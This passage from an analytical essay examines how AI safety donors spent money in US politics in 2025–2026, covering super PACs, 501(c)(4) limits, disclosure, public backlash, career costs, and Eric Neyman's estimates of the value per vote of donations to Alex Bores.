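Anthropic's two gifts free up other donors' money, and they may also raise the legal limit on what Public First Action can spend on elections. Election work cannot be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must stay below half of spending. The group had raised about $100 million by late July, including $40 million from Anthropic. If it spends the full $100 million, just under $50 million can go to elections, and the $60 million from other donors can cover that. Without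 Anthropic's money, the limit would be just under $30 million. The IRS has no fixed percentage, so the real limit could be lower.

When the restriction became public, Transformer asked whether Public First was "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". Its super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending by then. But the group had other donors, and in the second quarter it sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, according to Axios. The mistaken belief that Anthropic was paying for elections probably also helped, by making Public First look stronger while it was still raising money.

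### Why capped money may do more

Staff of AI companies can give directly to candidates, which Anthropic itself cannot do. According to Transformer, Anthropic employees who had given to candidates by the end of March 2026 gave over $12,500 each on average. The three largest donors gave about $285,000 between them, almost a third of the total. These figures imply that only about 70 employees gave. OpenAI employees made 162 donations totaling more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors there seem to work on safety.

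Scott Wiener received more than $110,000 from Anthropic employees, more than anyone except Alex Bores. In April, Anthropic set up AnthroPAC, which employees fund with gifts of up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The PAC had raised $119,019 when Transformer reported on it, but had not chosen any candidates to support.

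A dollar of hard money may do more than a dollar given to a super PAC, partly because the campaign controls how it is spent. Super PACs also spend some of their money on salaries, which are often high. Broadcasters must charge candidates their lowest advertising rates in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, but can charge super PACs more. Brendan Steinhauser, who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates want their campaigns fully funded first and outside help second.

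Nobody has measured how large the advantage is, and the cap limits how much donors can benefit from it. Suppose a dollar given to Bores's campaign did three times as much as a dollar of outside spending. Matching the $13.2 million that Public First spent on Bores would still have taken $4.4 million, or the maximum primary donation from 1,257 people. That is about 18 times the number of people at Anthropic who gave to any candidate. Each donation would also have stayed on the public record permanently, which can hurt the donor in some later careers.

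### Parties and candidates can now coordinate

On June 30, 2026, in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission, the Supreme Court removed the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The limit had been $65,300 for most House candidates, according to *NRSC v. FEC*, a note by Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the Court accepted only one reason for restricting campaign money, which is to prevent the exchange of donations for official favours or the appearance of it. The Court decided that donation caps, disclosure rules and earmarking rules already served that purpose.

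The ruling makes giving to a party more useful for people who can afford $44,300 a year. If 70 Anthropic employees each gave that much to the same national party committee, the committee would have another $3.1 million a year to spend in coordination with its candidates. Hong and colleagues expect more use of joint fundraising committees, which let a donor give to a candidate and a party together.

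But a donor may not tell the party which candidate to help. An earmarked gift counts towards the $3,500 limit for that candidate. Parties also choose races in order to win seats, so they would often support a candidate who opposes AI rules. The provision at issue covers general elections, while the AI networks spent mostly in primaries. Super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups still may not coordinate with candidates, so the ruling changes little for donors who want to give millions.

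### Disclosure, and an FEC that could not act

The public can see who gives to a super PAC, but often not where the money originally came from. When Public First Action gave its Democratic super PAC nearly $10 million, the filing listed Public First Action as the donor but none of the people who had funded it. Safety donors who want privacy can therefore use the same gap in the rules as industry donors.

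Some super PACs also time their spending so that they don't have to name their donors until after the vote. The Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes one, Lead Left, which legally timed more than $2.4 million in spending on Democratic primaries this way.

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC, alleging that two of Leading the Future's super PACs had hidden where their money went. Think Big had reported paying 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had reported paying 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The Campaign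 Legal Center suspects that the companies passed the money to established firms that did not want the public to know they were working for the AI industry.

The FEC could not rule on the complaint before the election. It needs four votes to open an investigation, and only two of its six seats were filled. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports that the commission had been short of members for 19 months and had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking penalties. The Senate was expected to confirm two Republicans on December 7, 2026, giving the FEC two members from each party, all four of whom would have to approve any penalty.

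Weak enforcement helps those willing to take legal risks more than it helps careful donors with unusual plans. The FEC also could not issue advisory opinions, its formal answers to questions about what the law allows, so an AI company unsure whether an agreement made it a federal contractor had to rely on its own lawyers.

### Spending $10 million in a month

Suppose an AI incident leads Congress to consider a testing law, and a donor wants to spend $10 million within a month. A 501(c)(4) can accept all of it at once, buy advertisements within days and hire an outside lobbying firm soon after. Public First Action took in $20 million in ten days in June 2026, according to Axios. A super PAC could accept the money just as fast, but would be most useful near an election.

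A charity could also take the $10 million, but little of it could go to lobbying for the law. If the charity already spent $7 million a year, the gift would raise its annual lobbying allowance from $500,000 to $1 million. It could use the rest for research or for advising agencies, if it had the staff.

Giving the same sum to candidates before a primary would take 2,857 people at $3,500 each. No donor can recruit that many in a month, and donors can't carry an unused 2026 allowance over to 2028. A donor who expects to be rich in 2028 can wait until then to choose a super PAC, but has to start recruiting other donors now. Colleagues on temporary visas can donate only if they get their green cards in time.

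## Does visible spending by safety donors provoke a backlash?

A donor who spends $10 million on AI policy within a month may still leave the cause worse off if the spending itself becomes the focus of public attention. Voters may turn against the candidate the donor wanted to help. Opponents may use the donors' names to discredit everyone who works on AI safety. The issue may start to look partisan, which would make it harder to get 60 votes in the Senate. Donors may also lose their chance of a government job. Avoiding one of these harms can make another worse. For example, donating anonymously protects a donor's career but gives opponents more to attack.

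### The Flynn race

The main precedent is a 2022 Democratic primary in Oregon. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who funded his brother's pandemic lobbying group, also supplied most of the money for the super PAC Protect Our Future. The PAC spent $11.4 million to support Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate who had researched AI policy and campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. That was a record for a single PAC supporting a candidate in a House primary, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022).

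Flynn came second out of nine, with about half as many votes as the winner, the state legislator Andrea Salinas. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put total spending for Flynn at $14 million, or $1,217 per vote, compared with $101 per vote for Salinas.

Voters had other reasons to reject Flynn, who had moved back to Oregon only in 2020, never tried to meet the mayor of the district's largest city, and upset environmentalists by attacking efforts to protect the northern spotted owl. But the spending drew attention to how little else there was to his campaign. A local Democratic organiser recalled that an hour of television often included three advertisements for Flynn, yet his history and platform remained unclear.

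Some of Protect Our Future's choices made the backlash worse. In the final days, the super PAC spent more than $800,000 attacking Salinas, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). Michigan Public (2022) reported that a rival candidate accused Flynn and Bankman-Fried of illegal coordination, an accusation Flynn's spokesman called "all fabricated". Another super PAC, set up to support Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. Voters learned only after the primary that the money came from Protect Our Future.

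*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that inexperience hurt Flynn more than the size of the donations did. Bankman-Fried gave about $2 million to support one other candidate and about $1 million each for four more. Their opponents also called them tools of the crypto industry, but these candidates had political experience and the attacks mostly failed. The post argues that voters probably don't react much more strongly to $10 million than to $1 million. That may be true when voters read the figure in a news story, but $10 million also buys far more advertisements, which voters notice even if they don't read the news.

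The campaign also risked alienating Salinas, who won the primary. Her supporters had to "dig deeply in their pockets" to answer the advertisements, according to *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD 6*, and she then faced a wealthy Republican in a close general election. The local organiser thought that donors who cared about pandemics would have achieved more by approaching Salinas. *EA shouldn’t try to exercise direct political power* argues more generally that influencing existing officials is more effective than electing members of the movement. Neither post shows that lobbying Salinas would have worked, but donors considering attacks on a likely winner should still take into account the damage to their relationship with that candidate.

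FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed that November. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and FTX's new managers asked politicians to return its donations. The scandal also affected people who had nothing to do with the Oregon race. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes how the founder of one new AI policy group was trying to distance himself from effective altruism, although he had once helped run a project to start student groups for the movement.

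Four years later, *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026), published on a conservative website, used the link to Bankman-Fried against Anthropic. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, though its bankruptcy managers have since sold the stake. The forum post concluded in 2022 that ties to effective altruism did a candidate little harm, because Flynn's opponents attacked the crypto connection instead, but that conclusion is now out of date.

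### What voters do when they learn who paid

In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack advertisement from an outside group and told some of them about the group's donors. Those who learned about the donors were more supportive of the candidate under attack, which suggests that they discounted the advertisement. The effect depended partly on how the researchers presented the information.

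Two years later, in *Attacks without Consequence?*, Dowling and Wichowsky reported three experiments with negative advertisements that were identical except for the sponsor. Candidates did better when a party attacked their opponent than when they did it themselves, and better still when an outside group did it. The most likely reason was that many voters didn't connect the group's advertisement with the candidate it helped. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015) that disclosing an unknown group's donors removed its advantage over a candidate's own attack.

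These experiments showed participants the donors' names. In a real race, most voters see an advertisement several times and never hear who funded the group behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that an ad campaign gains a candidate 2 points among voters who don't know who paid for it and loses 4 points among those who do. It helps the candidate as long as fewer than a third of voters know. In a quiet primary very few would, but in Flynn's race the donor was the main news story.

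In an October 2026 poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC (Landymore, 2026, *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*). This suggests that the penalty for AI money could be large, but people often say the same about any unpopular donor and then vote for their usual party. Super PACs also can't legally donate to candidates, so voters won't face the situation the question describes.

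The poll came from Guardrails Action, which is tied to the super PAC Guardrails Alliance. If voters punish any candidate backed by AI super PAC money, they should also punish the candidates Guardrails Alliance backs. The group's leaders presumably expect voters to distinguish money spent to support AI rules from money spent to oppose them.

Visible spending by safety donors may or may not provoke a backlash among voters. Safety donors want things that most voters want, so a voter who learned who paid and why might not mind. But voters may learn only that the money came from people at an AI company. In New York, Alex Bores rose in the polls after the AI industry attacked him, yet Lasher drew applause by rebuking both AI companies.

 

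Bores benefited from his opponents' spending, so a safety donor may achieve more by publicising who is attacking a candidate than by paying for another advertisement supporting the candidate.

### The story about hidden funders

Critics have attacked safety funders over activities that had little to do with elections. In October 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised a Politico report that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related issue. A fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

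The arrangement was legal. According to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said the foundation was separate from Horizon, which ran the fellowship, and denied that it had a say in choosing or placing fellows. His statement answers the charge that a donor was giving fellows orders, but it doesn't fully answer the concern that a funder can shape policy by deciding which kind of expert Congress can get for free.

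The same article quotes a researcher, Raji, who argued that a licensing system for AI would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. This is a form of regulatory capture, where rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Two years later, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge against Anthropic. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

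Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Smaller developers of frontier models still have some duties under the law, such as reporting serious incidents, but the heaviest duties fall on companies like Anthropic.

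Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker added that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and adding to opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that the public's distrust came mainly from the industry's failure to deliver promised benefits. Kahn sides with Amodei on regulation, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

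The charge of regulatory capture is weak against SB 53, which requires no licence and places the lightest burden on small companies. It is stronger against a system in which the government must approve each release, because a large company has the money to wait for approval and a small one may not. Safety donors who want such a system should expect to face the charge again whatever their motives, and could answer part of it by first paying someone to draft exemptions for small companies.

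### Subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to subpoena Encode and the Midas Project about their funding. Both groups had criticised its plan to become a for-profit company, and Encode had also helped to draft SB 53. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, a sheriff served Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin at home with a subpoena for his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees.

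OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were part of the company's legal fight with Elon Musk, in which Encode had taken Musk's side. OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were backing its critics. Calvin replied that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. In an account that Zvi reprints in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said a subpoena to Encode's office about its funders might have been in good faith, but the demand for private messages about a bill was not.

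The tactic also drew public criticism from within OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". But a small nonprofit still needs lawyers and weeks of staff time to answer such a demand, even if it has nothing to hide. A donor who funds criticism of a large company should therefore also budget for legal defence.

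### The attacks of September 2026

In mid-September 2026, several Trump officials criticized effective altruism within days of each other. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Sacks described groups with ties to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Conservative outlets published stories about safety donors' money the same week. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) called Moskovitz a "Dem megadonor", and *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) questioned the independence of groups that warn about AI. In late October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to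 win public support for a slowdown.

Political spending probably did not set off these attacks. Scribner reports that the attacks followed calls by prominent AI figures for slower development, and the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February. But years of grants gave critics names and sums to publish, and without these they would have had to argue more about whether the warnings were right.

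The attacks don't seem to have worked well so far. Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic and its rivals about two weeks after calling fears of AI a hoax, and most Republicans in that month's Associated Press poll still thought AI was developing too quickly. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but that poll came too soon to measure the campaign's effect.

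The attacks could do more damage among Republican politicians than among voters. Forlini reports that some people fear the attacks will undo the agreement that was forming on AI rules. A Republican senator who privately favours outside audits now has to consider whether a rival will call such audits an effective altruist idea.

### Should Public First Action name its donors?

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but does not name the people who fund it. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs by spring 2026. None of that money could have been Anthropic's restricted gift. Leading the Future's super PACs named their donors, but its nonprofit did not. The AI company Perplexity also gave Leading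 the Future $100,000 through a separate entity.

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of Public First's super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Transformer concedes that secrecy about a dangerous AI model is a different problem from secrecy about a donation. Donors may also have good reasons for privacy, such as working for an employer on the other side or hoping for a government job.

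Secrecy hurts even a group that has done nothing wrong, because the group can't disprove an accusation. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* warned that Anthropic, a federal contractor, could secretly fund elections through Public First. The conditions on Anthropic's disclosed gifts forbid that, but outsiders can't check where the rest of Public First's money came from. By contrast, Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, could answer OpenAI's suspicion about Musk's money with a joke.

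Naming donors would make some advertisements less persuasive, if the experiments are right. But Abby Wood's survey experiments in *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information* (2023) found that voters reward candidates for being open about money. A reasonable compromise would be for Public First Action to name, before the vote, everyone who gives more than, say, $100,000 for elections. Smaller donors, and those who pay only for research or public education, could stay private. Flynn's supporters got the benefits of neither secrecy nor openness, since the press already knew about Bankman-Fried and the late disclosure led to another story.

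### What donors may lose

Some government employers look up applicants' political donations. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* distinguishes about 4,000 political appointees, who run agencies and advise the president, from about 2.4 million civil servants, who do the government's daily work. Recruiters check appointees' loyalty closely, and the post reports one case in which someone lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier. The law forbids hiring civil servants based on their party.

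Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, found that this division held from 1997 to 2019. Many appointees left when the presidency changed parties, but other staff showed almost no such cycle. The Trump administration may have weakened the division. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Loyalty tests and MAGA checks* (2025) that career civil servants were also facing screening.

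The career post estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats currently makes it about 20% harder to become a civil servant, though the effect is smaller for technical jobs. This is one person's guess after talking to people with experience. If "20% harder" means a 20% lower chance, someone with a 5% chance of such a job would fall to 4%. That loss is small for most AI researchers, but for the few who might run a government testing centre, it could outweigh anything their donation achieves.

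The post therefore suggests that the people best suited to government should hold back while others give. It puts the need at no more than about 40 such people, or roughly 5% of those qualified, which implies a pool of about 800. If the other 760 each gave one candidate the $3,500 maximum, the candidate would receive $2.66 million. Not donating offers only partial protection, however, because according to the post, a public association with effective altruism or AI safety may now be a bigger barrier than a donor's party. The attacks of September 2026 therefore also hurt people who have never donated.

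### Both parties and many donors

An individual can't become neutral by giving to both parties. According to the career post, someone who has given to the "wrong" party may need to give about five times as much to the other and explain a change of heart. The post suggests that each donor pick one party, so that safety donors as a group support both. The drawback is that each donor must pass over the best candidates in the other party.

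For an organisation, supporting both parties makes more sense. Public First's separate Republican and Democratic arms make it harder to describe AI safety as a Democratic project, but only if people know about both. Bankman-Fried said after FTX collapsed that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats but had kept the Republican gifts secret. He was therefore known as a Democratic donor, and the secret gifts did not improve his causes' reputation among Republican voters.

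Having many donors helps rebut the charge that one billionaire is buying a seat, but it also matters where they live. Flynn had about 450 contributions from outside Oregon, many from effective altruists giving the maximum. The local organiser counted fewer than ten from Oregonians outside Flynn's family, compared with more than 750 for Salinas, and saw this as a warning sign that donors elsewhere had missed. Safety donors could check for local support before they spend, since the public records that reveal their donations also show who else is giving.

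## How much is one more political dollar worth to a safety donor?

In October 2025 Eric Neyman, who leads a small group that compares donation opportunities, published one of the few public estimates of how much a political donation helps AI safety. The estimate is for donations made to Alex Bores on October 20, the day he entered the race for New York's 12th District. Neyman first estimated how much a donation raises Bores's chance of winning, and then how much a win would lower existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or suffers some equally permanent catastrophe.

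### From dollars to a seat

An extra vote matters only if Bores would otherwise have lost narrowly, so Neyman first estimated the chance of a narrow defeat. He guessed that Micah Lasher would average 35% of the vote, Bores 25% and the city council member Erik Bottcher 15%. A statistical model of how far the result might differ from those guesses gave Bores a 1.45% chance of losing by less than one percentage point. Recent primaries in the district drew about 90,000 votes, so 1,000 votes is about 1.1 percentage points, and the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes is about 1.6%.

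Neyman also tried a cruder method, which gave a lower but similar estimate. If every winning margin from 0 to 30 points is equally likely, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the race is decided by less than a point. Bores had about a 2 in 3 chance of finishing in the top two and, if he did, a 1 in 2 chance of finishing second. Multiplying these three probabilities gives about a 1 in 90 chance, or 1.1%, that Bores would lose by less than a point.

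Neyman assumed that $100 of advertising wins one vote in an ordinary primary, and tripled that figure because Manhattan is expensive and its candidates are well funded. At $300 each, 1,000 votes would cost $300,000 and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or about $190,000 per point.

| Step | Gift on launch day | Gift later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising alone | $190,000 per point | $190,000 per point |
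| Early money is worth 2.5 times or twice as much | $75,000 | $95,000 |
| Opponents' response cancels 10% of the benefit | $85,000 | $105,000 |

Early money counts for more because unions and politicians prefer to endorse candidates who look able to win, and they judge that partly by early fundraising. Political operatives told Neyman that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money. He used the low end of that range because operatives have a reason to hurry donors.

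Only the turnout came from records. Neyman had no good source for the $100, so he combined his intuition with figures that experts mention casually. The 10% deduction was also a guess, and perhaps should have been an increase. He thought a big industry campaign against Bores might cost about $2 million. Leading the Future spent four times that, and Neyman later concluded that its attacks had improved Bores's chances by bringing him favourable press coverage.

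Michael Dickens, who also researches where to donate, rebuilt the model using ranges instead of single numbers. For gifts made in 2025 after launch day, he put a 50% chance on the true cost being between $36,000 and $380,000 per point. Neyman's 50% range for launch day was narrower, at $40,000 to $170,000. Dickens thought the model's structure was reasonable and, after a quick look at published studies, accepted $300 as a central guess for the price of a vote. But he thought the real price could easily be several times higher or lower, and this was by far the largest source of uncertainty in the result.

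A gift can be worth making even when the cost per vote is very uncertain. If a vote is equally likely to cost $100 or $1,000, a $1,000 gift gains 5.5 votes on average, compared with 3.3 if the cost is known to be $300. But the $100 case contributes 5 of those 5.5 votes, so a donor should ask whether $100 can really gain a vote. Neyman's colleague Zach Stein-Perlman warns that people who fill in such ranges without serious effort get predictably flawed models.

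### From a seat to existential risk

Neyman thinks that generally wise decisions about AI by the US government, compared with generally unwise ones, would lower existential risk by about 5 percentage points. He gives Congress 10% of the government's influence and guesses that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He then doubles the result, because Bores might go on to a more powerful job:

*5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000*

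At $85,000 per percentage point, 100 points of win probability cost $8.5 million. That amount wouldn't buy a certain win, because later dollars have less effect than the first ones, but it lets us compare the cost of a win with the resulting reduction in risk. If $8.5 million reduces existential risk by 0.02 percentage points, reducing it by a full percentage point costs $425 million.

All four numbers in the formula are personal judgements that no election result could test. Neyman's 2% is almost 11 times an average member's 0.19% share of Congress, even though Bores would be a newcomer. Neyman argued that colleagues would listen to Bores because he might be the only member who both understood AI safety and put it first. A member can also sometimes get a small item into a $7 trillion budget, and Neyman estimated that a Bores win would add about $50 million a year, on average, to federal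 funding for safety research.

The estimate does not specify what a different winner would have done with the seat, and Lasher promised much the same AI agenda. If having Lasher in Congress is worth three-quarters as much as having Bores there, electing Bores instead brings only a quarter of the benefit, and the cost rises to $1.7 billion per percentage point of risk reduction.

The doubling is also fragile because half of the donation's estimated value came from jobs that Bores would probably never hold. Neyman estimated that Bores, once in the House, would have a 4% chance of becoming a senator, 4% of reaching the cabinet, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president.

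### The price in April

Six months later, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman raised Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%. The race looked closer than he had expected, which made each vote about 1.5 times as valuable. But he now expected $3,500 to bring in about five votes instead of 12, a drop by a factor of about 2.5, because everyone was spending more and he had grown more doubtful about campaign money. The bonus for early donations had also ended. Applying these changes to the original $190,000 gives about $317,000 per point, nearly four times the launch-day price.

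Neyman also thought the seat had become more valuable. His contacts in Washington told him that advisers were warning members of Congress not to take pro-safety positions, for fear that Leading the Future would attack them too. A win for Bores would have made the group look weak. Neyman didn't estimate how much more the seat was worth. If winning it still reduced existential risk by 1 in 5,000, reducing that risk by a percentage point would have cost about $1.6 billion in April.

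At that price, the risk to a donor's career could outweigh the good the gift does. Neyman guessed that a donation has a 10% chance of keeping a technical researcher from getting a government job they seek. For a researcher who has a 10% chance of wanting such a job and would do 2% as much good in it as Bores would do in Congress, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02, equivalent to lowering Bores's chance of winning by 0.02 percentage points. A $7,000 gift on launch day raised that chance by about 0.08 points, four times the loss. A $3,500 gift in April raised it by about 0.011 points, roughly half the loss. Someone who plans to support several candidates can spread the career risk across all of them, so the risk matters most for a person who gives only once.

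### What $19 million bought

At $300 a vote, the $19 million that Rogelberg counts in outside groups' spending for Bores would have bought about 63,000 votes. If turnout was close to the usual 90,000, Lasher won with about 35,000 votes, and Bores finished a few thousand behind. So even if that money had won Bores every vote he got, it would have cost more than $540 a vote.

Opposing money explains part of the shortfall. Leading the Future and Michael Bloomberg together spent $18 million on the other side, so much of the money may have cancelled out. But $300 per vote is far too low as an average price, because at that price the $37 million from both sides would have moved about 123,000 votes, more than the usual turnout. Much of the late money probably paid for advertisements aimed at people who had already made up their minds.

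This doesn't refute the launch-day estimate. Neyman's $300 figure applied to a campaign that had raised perhaps $3 million, and he rated super PAC spending at about a quarter of the value of early gifts to the candidate. Donors can't assume that a price estimated at the start of a race still holds at the end, or that the price for capped gifts also applies to unlimited ones. Someone who gave $1 million to a super PAC in June because of an estimate published the previous October probably paid many times the estimated price.

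### What the defeat shows

Bores's defeat is weak evidence against Neyman's probabilities, since Neyman gave Bores only a 30% chance of winning. A sceptic who gave Bores a 5% chance would have put the probability of defeat at 95%, compared with Neyman's 70%. A reader who initially thought either was equally likely to be right should move from 50–50 to about 58–42 in the sceptic's favour. A run of defeats would be much stronger evidence against Neyman, because ten candidates who each have a 30% chance all lose less than 3% of the time.

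The margin is more informative than who won, because a donation was valuable only if the race was close. A margin of a few thousand votes is about 2 to 4 points at the usual turnout. Neyman's cruder model gave roughly a one in ten chance of a margin below 3 points, so the race was closer than that model would suggest. His guess about closeness therefore held up fairly well, but the estimated price per vote held up badly once spending grew.

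### Candidates, charities and lobbyists

In December 2025, Neyman wrote that gifts to Bores that month were about 25 times as good as gifts to standard AI safety charities, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for research. For donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover, his estimate was about ten times. The first estimate is higher because it also counts benefits if there is no takeover, which he considers 75% likely. He thinks the future would have only a 20% chance of going extremely well in that case, and that competent, honest people in power would improve those odds.

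One reason the difference is so large is that charities have more money available. Foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to candidates, so they compete to fund research, which lowers the value of the next dollar spent there. Dickens partly agrees, arguing in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research. That supports political spending in general, but doesn't specifically support giving to candidates.

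In *Stop asking “how good is this” to decide between donation opportunities*, Stein-Perlman says the team will currently pay up to about $700 million in political donations, or up to $3 billion in gifts to charities, to make the long-term future 1% better. These figures imply that the next political dollar does about 4.3 times as much good as the next charitable one. After tax, the ratio falls to about 1.8 for a donor whose shares cost almost nothing.

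The unit differs slightly from a percentage point of existential risk, but a rough comparison is still useful. Neyman's launch-day figure of $425 million easily meets the $700 million standard. The April figure of $1.6 billion meets it only if the seat had become at least 2.3 times as valuable, yet Neyman still called Bores the best opportunity available then.

The most quoted comparison is between political gifts and gifts to 501(c)(4) groups. In a reply to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, Stein-Perlman wrote that some gifts to politicians and PACs "seem 5x as impactful as the best c4s". The reply contains no calculation, so readers can't tell which assumption produces the 5x figure. The figure also doesn't add much independent support to Neyman's estimates, because Stein-Perlman and Neyman work together, as Neyman explains in *My working group on the best donation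 opportunities*.

Stein-Perlman's later argument also limits how far the claim applies. If an opportunity is far better than the rest, a good adviser keeps sending money to it until the next dollar there is worth no more than a dollar elsewhere. A fivefold advantage can last only where something stops donors from giving more, such as the $3,500 limit on gifts to a candidate. Stein-Perlman therefore treats about the first $50,000 a year from each donor as the especially valuable part, so a donor with $10 million for politics should not expect the fivefold advantage on the other $9.95 million.

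Some lobbying groups also need extra money more than others. According to the same discussion, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute had received very large grants, while the AI Policy Network was looking for money. Stein-Perlman was positive about extra funding for the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project. For a donor choosing between a crowded primary and an underfunded lobbying team, the ratio may therefore be very different from five to one.

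Some small donors doubt that the advisers stop in time. One commented on Stein-Perlman's post that, late on the first day of a campaign, someone connected to the group had pressed them to recruit another donor. That person already knew that fundraising had gone extremely well and that another gift was worth much less, the donor wrote, but said so only afterwards. Stein-Perlman replied that the team usually sets a target and stops recommending a candidate once donors reach it. Bores was an exception because the team thought the campaign could use more money than it could raise.

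Training people for government jobs may be the closest competing use of the money. Neyman guessed that it costs $500,000 to $1 million to create one career in AI governance that would not otherwise exist, so $8.5 million would pay for roughly ten. He thought having Bores in Congress was worth substantially more than ten such careers, though perhaps less than ten times as much. That makes the seat worth between ten and 100 careers. At the April price, the equivalent sum was about $32 million, which would pay for 32 to 63 careers. On Neyman's numbers, training staff could therefore have been the better use of money by then.

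After the defeat, *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* (2026) still advised Americans to give directly to high-value candidates. But it did so partly to defend US democracy from Donald Trump, so a donor who cares only about AI can't adopt its ranking unchanged.

### The same model in a fast world

Neyman's formula assumes that Congress keeps its share of influence and that Bores has years to build a career. Rapid AI progress could undermine both assumptions. If the president and the security agencies make more of the decisions, Congress's share might fall from 10% to 5%. If the most important decisions come within a few years, Bores would have no time to reach higher office, and the doubling disappears:

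*5% × 5% × 2% × 1 = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000*

The seat is now worth a quarter as much, and reducing existential risk by one percentage point costs $1.7 billion even at the launch-day price. For the gift to keep its original value, the government's decisions would have to change existential risk by 20 percentage points instead of 5.

That is possible, but it's a strong claim. If overall risk is 25% and wise and unwise governments are equally likely, a 20-point difference means a risk of 15% under a wise government and 35% under an unwise one. If half of the important decisions come before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the difference has to be 40 points to make up for the lost influence, with risks of 5% and 45%. The difference can't keep growing this way, because a probability can't go below zero or above 100%.

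Neyman says that, for a donor who cares only about AI takeover, a political gift in December 2025 did ten times as much good as a research gift. The table starts from that ratio and shows how it changes under other assumptions. A ratio below 1 means the research fund is the better choice.

| Assumptions | Gift in December 2025 | Gift in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
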